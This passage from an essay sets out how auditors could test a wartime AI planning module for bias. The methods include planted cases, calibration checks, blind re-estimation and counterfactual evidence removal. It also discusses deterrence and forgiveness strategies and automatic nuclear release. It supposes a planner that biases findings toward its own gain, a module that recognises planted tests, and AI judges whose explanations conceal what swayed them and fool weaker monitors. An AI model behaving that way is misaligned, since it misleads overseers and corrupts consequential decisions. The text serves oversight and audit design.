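Auditors can also add constructed incidents to the module's normal queue. They choose the cause of each incident, write the telemetry it would have produced, submit the file in the usual format, and compare the module's answer with the cause they chose. A biased module would find violations in innocent cases more often than it did when engineers tested it before the war, especially when the planner had more to gain.

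In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report on systems that rewrite their own prompts, Wahi (2026) recommends planting test cases that no honest system can pass, so that a perfect score is evidence of cheating. Blue could do the same with a file from which the auditors have removed all the evidence about the cause. A module that still reports a 0.95 probability of attack must be relying on something other than the evidence, perhaps a conclusion that the planner slipped into the cover sheet.

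A high rate of false findings could have an innocent explanation, such as simulated debris strikes that look like jamming. A low rate is also weak evidence if the module recognises planted files, or if there are few of them. A module that wrongly finds violations in 5 per cent of innocent cases has almost a 5 per cent chance of making no errors in 60 such cases.

The auditors have to intercept the answers to planted cases before anyone acts on them, or the test could cause Blue to jam Red's satellites. Planted cases can therefore safely test the module and the officer, but not the release that would follow.

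### Calibration

A module is well calibrated if attacks occurred in about 90 per cent of the cases to which it gave a probability of 0.90, and likewise for other probabilities. Auditors collect cases whose causes are known, group them by stated probability, and compare that probability with the share of real attacks in each group. If only 70 of 100 cases rated at 0.90 were attacks, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

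However, an outdated prior could also produce this result. Suppose the module still uses a prior of three attacks in every ten silent satellites, although the true figure has fallen to one in ten. A case that it rates at 0.90 then has a true probability of only 0.70, even if the module interprets all the telemetry correctly. Auditors can check whether the prior is the cause by recalculating the module's answers with the correct one.

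Good calibration doesn't rule out bias either. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight models that return a probability for each option instead of text, much as Blue's module would. One of the best calibrated, Perplexity Decider, had an average calibration error of about 7 percentage points on a set of user questions. On the same set, a claim that most people preferred the worse answer changed 26% of its verdicts, beyond the changes that repetition caused. A module can also overstate the probability of attack when release is valuable and understate it otherwise, so the errors cancel out. Auditors should therefore check calibration separately for high and low stakes.

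### Release value and defeat

The last two tests use Blue's real incidents. In the first, an analyst who doesn't know the findings uses the sealed plans to calculate what the release value was at the time of each incident. Other analysts reread the evidence with all information about the stakes removed and make their own estimates of the probability of attack. If the original estimates are higher than these blind estimates, and the gap grows as release value rises, the process is probably biased.

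Red may attack satellites most often on the nights when they matter most to both sides, so real attacks could make findings rise with release value. Auditors need the blind estimates to check this, because those estimates should then rise too. If the blind estimates average 0.55 at both low and high release values, while the original estimates average 0.55 and 0.75, real attacks are a poor explanation for the rise, though the officer may have had information that never reached the file. If the planner chose the sensors, both sets of estimates could be wrong in the same way, so auditors should also check whether Blue followed its fixed collection list.

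To test whether findings cluster when Blue is losing, auditors define "losing" before looking at the findings, for example as a net loss of ground over the previous three days. They then compare the rate of findings per incident on losing days with the rate on other days. Suppose there are 12 incidents on losing days, eight of which lead to findings, and 12 on other days, two of which do. If the ten findings were scattered at random among the 24 incidents, eight or more would fall on losing days about 2 per cent of the time.

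This would fit a planner that seeks release when it most needs it, but also a Red offensive that included real attacks on satellites. The blind estimates also help distinguish these explanations. Auditors should count only ground lost before the outage, since losing a satellite may itself cause Blue to lose ground.

One alarming result among the five tests isn't conclusive. If each test has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, an unbiased process has a 23 per cent chance of failing at least one.

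### Why reading the explanations is not enough

Checking the module's reasons for any mention of the stakes would take much less work. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues tested how much such reasons reveal in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026). They had six language models choose the better of two answers and briefly explain the choice. They labeled each answer, for example with a claim that it dated from 1950 or 2025, and then swapped the labels.

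On factual questions, swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer by 30 percentage points, but its explanations never mentioned a date. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) had earlier found no mention of any label in two models' explanations. The models in both studies are now old, and newer models' explanations may mention such influences more often.

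Some models did mention the labels, but these mentions were a poor guide to how much the labels affected their choices. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 referred to the date in about half of their explanations on factual questions, and their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Both also often mentioned labels giving the author's ethnicity, which hardly affected their choices. An auditor who relied on the explanations would therefore have missed GPT-4o's bias and suspected Gemma and Qwen of an ethnic bias that barely existed.

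Having a second AI read the explanations may not help. In Howe and Carroll's experiments, weaker monitors accepted reasoning that broke the written principles. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three AI judges rate explanations of why a system had denied a request. The judges gave 84 to 89 per cent of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, but these ratings had almost no relation to whether the explanations matched the system's real reasons. One judge did far better when asked whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved.

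Blue's auditors can ask the module which item of evidence, if removed, would have changed its answer, then remove that item and run the file again. If the module names the radio intercept but still finds a violation without it, the finding did not depend on the intercept as the module claimed.

### Before or after release

A review before release can prevent harm, but it delays Blue's response to a real attack. Suppose, as before, that a false finding does 90 units of harm and a missed violation does 10, and that the officer is ready to sign at a probability of 0.90. If a six-hour review would catch half of all false findings and block no correct ones, it prevents an average of 0.5 × 0.10 × 90, or 4.5, units of harm. The delay matters only if the attack was real, so the review is worthwhile if the delay would then do less than 4.5 / 0.90, or 5, units of harm, which is half the harm of missing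 the violation.

If the plan would destroy a Red satellite, Blue should usually audit the finding before acting, because the loss can't be undone. Jamming can also have effects that Blue can't reverse, since Red may retaliate before Blue switches the jammer off. Auditing only afterwards makes sense if Blue can undo most of the harm and would lose much of the benefit by waiting, for instance when it needs jamming to protect a convoy already under fire.

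In an hour, reviewers can confirm that Blue ran every check on the collection list, look for repeated requests in the log, and rerun the file with different stakes. Some of these checks are mechanical, and Wahi recommends that a mechanical rejection override an AI's approval, but never the reverse. A missing radar search would then block release no matter how persuasive the module's assessment was. The tests that need many incidents and a long search for debris can only happen afterwards.

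### Who audits

The auditors should not work for the campaign staff or for the team that built the module, and neither group should be able to appoint them or edit their report. They need security clearance, the raw records and the right to run tests without warning. As soon as each record is made, Blue should also send a copy to a body outside the chain of command. After the Gulf of Tonkin incident, the agency that had mishandled the intercepts also controlled the release of the fullest study of them.

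A second AI system can help auditors get through the volume of files, but they should not assume that its errors are independent of the module's. Lukassen and colleagues found that misleading cues changed the verdicts of two different kinds of AI judge on largely the same prompts. People should therefore reread a random sample of files, including cases where every system agreed and cases where the module found no violation. If auditors checked only findings of violation, they would catch false findings but miss overlooked violations, and would push the module towards never finding any.

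### When the truth stays disputed

In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins made by fungi as weapons in South-East Asia. Refugees from Laos, many of them Hmong, had described a yellow substance that fell from aircraft and made people ill. Haig's physical evidence was a leaf and stem sample from Cambodia in which a laboratory had found the toxins. The accusation was useful to the Reagan administration, which at the time wanted Congress to pay for new American chemical weapons. This doesn't show that officials disbelieved the accusation.

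United Nations experts investigated but could not reach a firm conclusion in 1982. The next year the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and others proposed that the yellow spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which contain large amounts of pollen. British government scientists found no toxins in the samples they tested. Critics also argued that American interviewers asked leading questions and spoke mostly to refugees who already claimed to have seen an attack. Most outside scientists came to doubt the accusation, but the United States has never withdrawn it, and some specialists still defend it.

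If Blue's incidents remain disputed for this long, its auditors can't leave them out. Suppose that after 20 findings, investigators have confirmed six, refuted two and failed to settle 12. Counting only the settled cases gives a false-finding rate of 25 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 10 to 70 per cent, and auditors should report that whole range. The settled cases may also be unrepresentative, because an innocent cause such as a debris cloud may be easier to prove than a cyberattack.

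Planted cases and calibration require known answers. The other three tests do not, so auditors can use them to find out whether the stakes affected a judgement even if nobody ever learns what happened to the satellite. In the yellow rain dispute, auditors could have checked in 1981 whether interviewers also questioned refugees who had reported no attack, and whether laboratories had tested leaves from places where nobody had reported an attack.

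## Limiting what one finding can release, and the cost of missed violations

Blue may never learn whether a particular finding was true, but it can limit in advance how much harm a false one can do. So far, a finding has lifted the whole restraint, which was worth 15 points to the planner. Lifting only part of the restraint does less damage when Blue is wrong about Red and gives the planner less to gain from a finding.

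When a release was worth 15 points and the expected penalty was 10, the planner's threshold was zero. If a finding releases only 1 point, the same formula gives a threshold of 1 − 1/10, or 0.90, which matches the officer's. Dividing the release by fifteen has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by fifteen, as Blue had to do in the earlier example.

### Making a release smaller

Blue can release in proportion to the violation, for instance by letting the planner jam one Red satellite for each one that Blue loses. Blue should size each step by how much it adds to the planner's best score, rather than by the number of satellites. If one Red satellite carries the targeting data for the whole front, jamming it alone might be worth 12 of the 15 points. The analyst who already works out release values for the auditors should do this calculation.

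Blue can also let each release expire. If a week of jamming is worth 15 points, spread evenly, twelve hours are worth about 1.1 points, and the planner's threshold is 0.89. Expiry also limits the damage from honest mistakes. Suppose Blue has two innocent incidents a day and wrongly finds a violation in 5 per cent of them, or one false finding every ten days. If a finding lifts the restraint for the rest of the war, the restraint will last about ten days on average. If each release lasts twelve hours, Blue will wrongly operate without the restraint about 5 per cent of the time. But some hours are worth far more than others, and on a night when Blue's line is about to break, the next twelve may be worth all 15 points.

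Reversible acts such as jamming should come first, because evidence keeps arriving after Blue has acted. But the planner's gains may outlast a reversible act. If Blue's troops take a town while Blue is jamming Red's satellites, they will presumably keep it after the jamming stops, and a planner that scores by ground held will have gained from a release that Blue later regrets.

A waiting period between the finding and the release gives Blue time to run its checks and ask Red for an explanation. Red will deny an attack whether or not it made one, so a bare denial is weak evidence. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* models players whose agreements sometimes break down by mistake. Forgiveness survives in the model if apologies are sincere, which depends on how much the apologizer gives up. Red could give up some protection by switching off its drone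 jammers for an hour. If Blue's satellite then started working again, Blue would also have good evidence that spillover from the jammers had caused the outage.

If later evidence lowers the probability of a violation below the standard for release, the restraint should return automatically. Neither the planner nor the staff using the released plans should decide whether the evidence has fallen below that standard, because both would lose if the restraint returned. The Gulf of Tonkin Resolution gave the President powers that were to expire when he himself determined that the region was reasonably secure, unless Congress ended them sooner.

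The United States applied several of these limits in 2023, after Russia suspended its part in New START, the treaty that caps the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists the steps. On 30 March the United States withheld its half-yearly data after confirming that Russia would not supply its own. On 1 June it also stopped notifying Russia of the status and location of missiles and launchers, revoked Russian inspectors' visas, and withheld telemetry from missile launches. It told Russia about the steps beforehand, offered to reverse them all, and kept to the treaty's central limits on the weapons.

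Russia did not return to compliance straight away. Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* reports a State Department official's account that Moscow "refused to change their current course" at talks in late May. The June steps had not yet taken effect, so the talks show only how Russia responded to the March step and any warning it had by then. The case was also much easier than Blue's, because Russia had announced its suspension and nobody had to attribute anything.

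### Small releases that add up

Fifteen releases worth 1 point each add up to the full 15, and each may be much easier to obtain than a single 15-point release. An officer has good reason to require less certainty for a small release. If wrongly jamming one satellite for an hour does as much harm as leaving one real attack unanswered, he should sign when the probability of a violation is at least 0.50, instead of 0.90. Fifteen findings at that threshold could lift the whole restraint, and if each barely met the threshold, about seven would be false.

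The chance of exposure may fall too, because few people will closely investigate an hour of jamming. If it drops from 0.25 to 0.02 and the penalty stays at 40, the expected penalty falls from 10 to 0.8. That is less than the 1 point the planner gains, so the planner's threshold is zero again.

Blue can prevent this by applying the standard of proof to the running total. Before each signature, the officer would add up what findings had released over the past month and ask whether the evidence justified a release of that size. He might accept 0.50 for the first hour of jamming but would need 0.90 by the fifteenth hour. A fixed ceiling that only ministers can exceed is cruder but harder to get round.

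### When caution invites violations

All these limits reduce what Red can expect to lose from a violation. Suppose that Red gains 5 from interfering with Blue's satellites and loses 10 from the jamming that follows a finding. If Blue finds a share d of violations and never makes a false finding, Red's expected gain from a violation is 5 − 10d, which is negative only if Blue finds more than half of them. If the standard of proof is so strict that Blue finds only 30 per cent, Red has an expected gain of 2 from each violation, and so an incentive to commit them.

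Accepting weaker evidence doesn't necessarily help. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, show that deterrence depends on how much an attack raises the chance of retaliation. If Blue is likely to punish Red anyway, Red has less to lose by attacking. Let d be the chance of a finding in a week when Red attacks, and f the chance in a week when it does nothing. Red's expected gain from attacking is then

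5 − 10(d − f)

The table applies this to a single detector under three standards of proof.

| Standard of proof | Finding if Red attacks | Finding if Red does nothing | Red's gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30% | 1% | +2.1 |
| Middle | 70% | 10% | −1.0 |
| Loose | 96% | 50% | +0.4 |

Only the middle standard deters Red. Under the loose one, Blue catches nearly every attack, but Red faces jamming half the time even if it does not attack. A biased planner therefore weakens deterrence as well as restraint. If its summaries raised the rate of false findings under the middle standard from 10 to 25 per cent without catching more real attacks, Red would gain 0.5 by attacking.

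Better detection can also encourage attacks. In one of Baliga and colleagues' examples, the United States sees signs of a North Korean cyberattack that could be a false alarm. It then learns to recognise a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and finds it in a quarter of attacks. An apparent attack without the snippet now seems more likely to be a false alarm, so the United States retaliates less often when the snippet is missing. As a result, North Korea attacks a third of the time, up from a quarter. Blue could have the same problem if it bought a sensor that sometimes proved an attack conclusively and its officers came to expect that proof every time.

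The same model provides an argument against graduated release, because a defender with a weaker response available may use it instead of the stronger one. Suppose Red loses 10 from full release and 4 from a single step. If full release is Blue's only response and the officer orders it after 60 per cent of violations, Red loses an average of 6 per violation, more than the 5 it gains. If the single step is also available, the officer may order full release after only 20 per cent of violations and the step after another 70 per cent. Blue then responds to 90 per cent of violations, but Red's average loss falls to 4.8, so Red attacks.

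Baliga and colleagues conclude that a defender can gain by ruling out the weaker response in advance. Blue could instead use that response first and hold back full release until the evidence is stronger. If the officer orders the weaker response after 90 per cent of violations, and stronger evidence later leads to full release in 60 per cent, Red loses 7.2 on average.

In the model, a defender also does better by committing to a response before any attack. In one example, the defender may see a moderate or a strong sign of attack. Without a commitment, it retaliates half the time after either sign, but with a commitment it retaliates three times in four after the strong sign and never after the moderate one. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019), the policy version, recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack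 is clear and forbearance when it isn't. This advice suits Blue, but in the model the defender reads evidence without bias and attackers never hit back after retaliation.

Waiting also makes jamming less useful militarily. If jamming is worth 15 points at first and loses 2 for every hour that Blue waits, it is worth only 3 after a six-hour waiting period. If Red knows about the waiting period, it can disable Blue's satellites at the start of a five-hour assault and finish before Blue is allowed to jam. In the meantime, Blue can do whatever needs no release, such as switching to backup links. It could also shorten the wait when its troops are under attack, but that is when the planner gains most from a false finding.

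### Answering some apparent violations and not others

Over a long war, each side has many chances to break a restraint and to answer the other's breaches. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* gives a common set of payoffs for this game. In each round, each side gets 3 if both keep the restraint and 1 if both break it. If only one side breaks it, that side gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each side does better by breaking the restraint, whatever the other does. Keeping it can be the better choice if the two sides will probably meet again and neither knows which round is the last.

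If Blue never answers a violation, Red can break the restraint in every round and take 5 while Blue gets 0. Tit-for-tat does the opposite, starting by keeping the restraint and then copying the other side's last move. It works well until somebody makes a mistake. If both sides play it and Red commits a violation by accident, Blue retaliates in the next round, Red retaliates in the round after, and they keep alternating until another mistake. That mistake may restore peace or leave both sides breaking the restraint. In the long run, the two sides spend equal time in all four combinations of moves, and each averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25, however rare the mistakes are.

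*The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) reports this drastic decline even at arbitrarily low error rates, and shows that some unconditional generosity can repair it without inviting exploitation. *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* (Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar) reports experiments in which accidental errors also reduced people's cooperation with a partner who followed tit-for-tat.

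Generous tit-for-tat ignores a violation with a fixed probability g. The best g is the largest that Red can't exploit. If Red breaks the restraint once and then returns to it, it gains 2 in that round, by taking 5 instead of 3. In the next round Blue retaliates with probability 1 − g, and Red then gets 0 instead of 3. The violation doesn't pay if

3(1 − g) ≥ 2, which means g ≤ 1/3

Red could instead break the restraint in every round and average 5g + (1 − g). That beats the 3 it would get from peace only if g is above one half, so the limit remains one third. Blue therefore forgives one apparent violation in three and retaliates for the other two. If both sides do this, an accidental violation leads to two retaliations on average before peace returns.

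Tit-for-two-tats, another forgiving strategy, retaliates only after two violations in a row. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* calls it much more robust to errors than tit-for-tat, but if Red knew that Blue was playing it, Red could break the restraint every second round and average 4. Forgiver, as *The Condition for Generous Trust* explains, retaliates once and then stops, whatever the other side has done in the meantime, which is close to an expiring release. In *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) simulated a large set of very simple strategies with errors, and Forgiver dominated the only cooperative outcome. A finding that lifts Blue's restraint for the rest of the war works like Grim, a strategy that never cooperates again after a single violation and was one of the two uncooperative outcomes in the simulations.

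The figure of one in three rests on two assumptions that fail in war. The first is that a mistake is a real violation committed by accident. Blue's typical mistake is to see a violation where there was none, so Red has nothing to apologise for and will take Blue's response as an unprovoked attack. The second is that errors occur at random, but a biased planner makes more of them when it has more to gain.

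The rounds of a war also differ. If Blue loses satellites during a decisive battle, it may be unable to make up for the loss later, and a side that expects defeat next week has few future rounds to protect. The two sides are fighting in several places, and a grievance at sea may affect what happens in orbit. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, found that players need to be more forgiving when there is such spillover.

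Blue knows which findings rest on weak evidence, so it should forgive those rather than choose at random. It can also keep a running estimate of Red's conduct. The players in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* do this and often identify a selfish partner after a few interactions. Repeated games give Blue a reason to answer some apparent violations and let others pass, but they can't establish what proportion it should answer.

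### Automatic release or a political decision

A good standard of proof won't deter Red if Red expects Blue's leaders to back down after a finding. Some strategists would therefore make the response automatic, and they have developed this argument furthest for nuclear weapons. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) recounts a proposal by Lowther and McGiffin that the United States may need an automated response system based on AI, because hypersonic and stealthy missiles leave leaders too little time to decide. Automation may also make a threat more believable, because a computer will carry it out even when doing so has become irrational. Leaders who switch on such a system commit themselves in advance, like Schelling's house buyer.

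Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on 800 people in the United Kingdom. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO sends missiles or strike aircraft. Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision, and others read that a computer would. Those who read about the computer put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and 20 per cent of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11 per cent of the others. Later surveys of the public and of 117 members of Parliament used milder wording, and the researchers call the evidence across all three surveys "somewhat inconsistent". They don't recommend giving computers this decision. The scenario also told respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed the computer system was on, whereas a rule kept secret in Blue's software would not affect what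 Red expects.

Cox and Williams, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote for the opposing view, see uses for AI in early warning but want accountable people to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American strike that wasn't happening. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a computer error and did not pass the report on. Another Soviet program, VRYAN, estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators gave it mainly data that fitted what they already believed, and its bias contributed to a nuclear scare that year. If the response to VRYAN's output had been automatic, its operators' suspicions would have led to an attack.

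Supporters of automatic release can fairly reply that leaders are biased too. Johnson had political reasons to want a finding in August 1964, and he didn't wait for a search for wreckage. A rule written in peacetime might have required one. Governments have also looked for arrangements between automatic release and leaving the decision to leaders. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances. The Soviet Dead Hand system, once active, checked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an official in a bunker, who would still make the final choice.

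Automatic release makes the most sense when an attack could destroy the leaders or cut them off before they could respond. The loss of one satellite does neither, and Blue's government can still decide the next morning. Automatic release would also remove the last person who might question a finding that the planner had influenced. If an act is lawful only as a reprisal, the decision legally belongs to the highest level of government anyway.

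If Blue chose the restraint itself, its leaders could announce in peacetime how they would answer a clear attack, and let a named commander order a small, reversible step that expires within hours. The leaders would decide on anything larger. The United States already delegates many decisions about cyber retaliation to the head of its Cyber Command, according to Baliga and colleagues. Strategists who expect leaders to hold back will say that this deters only small violations, and they may be right if Red also expects leaders to hold back.
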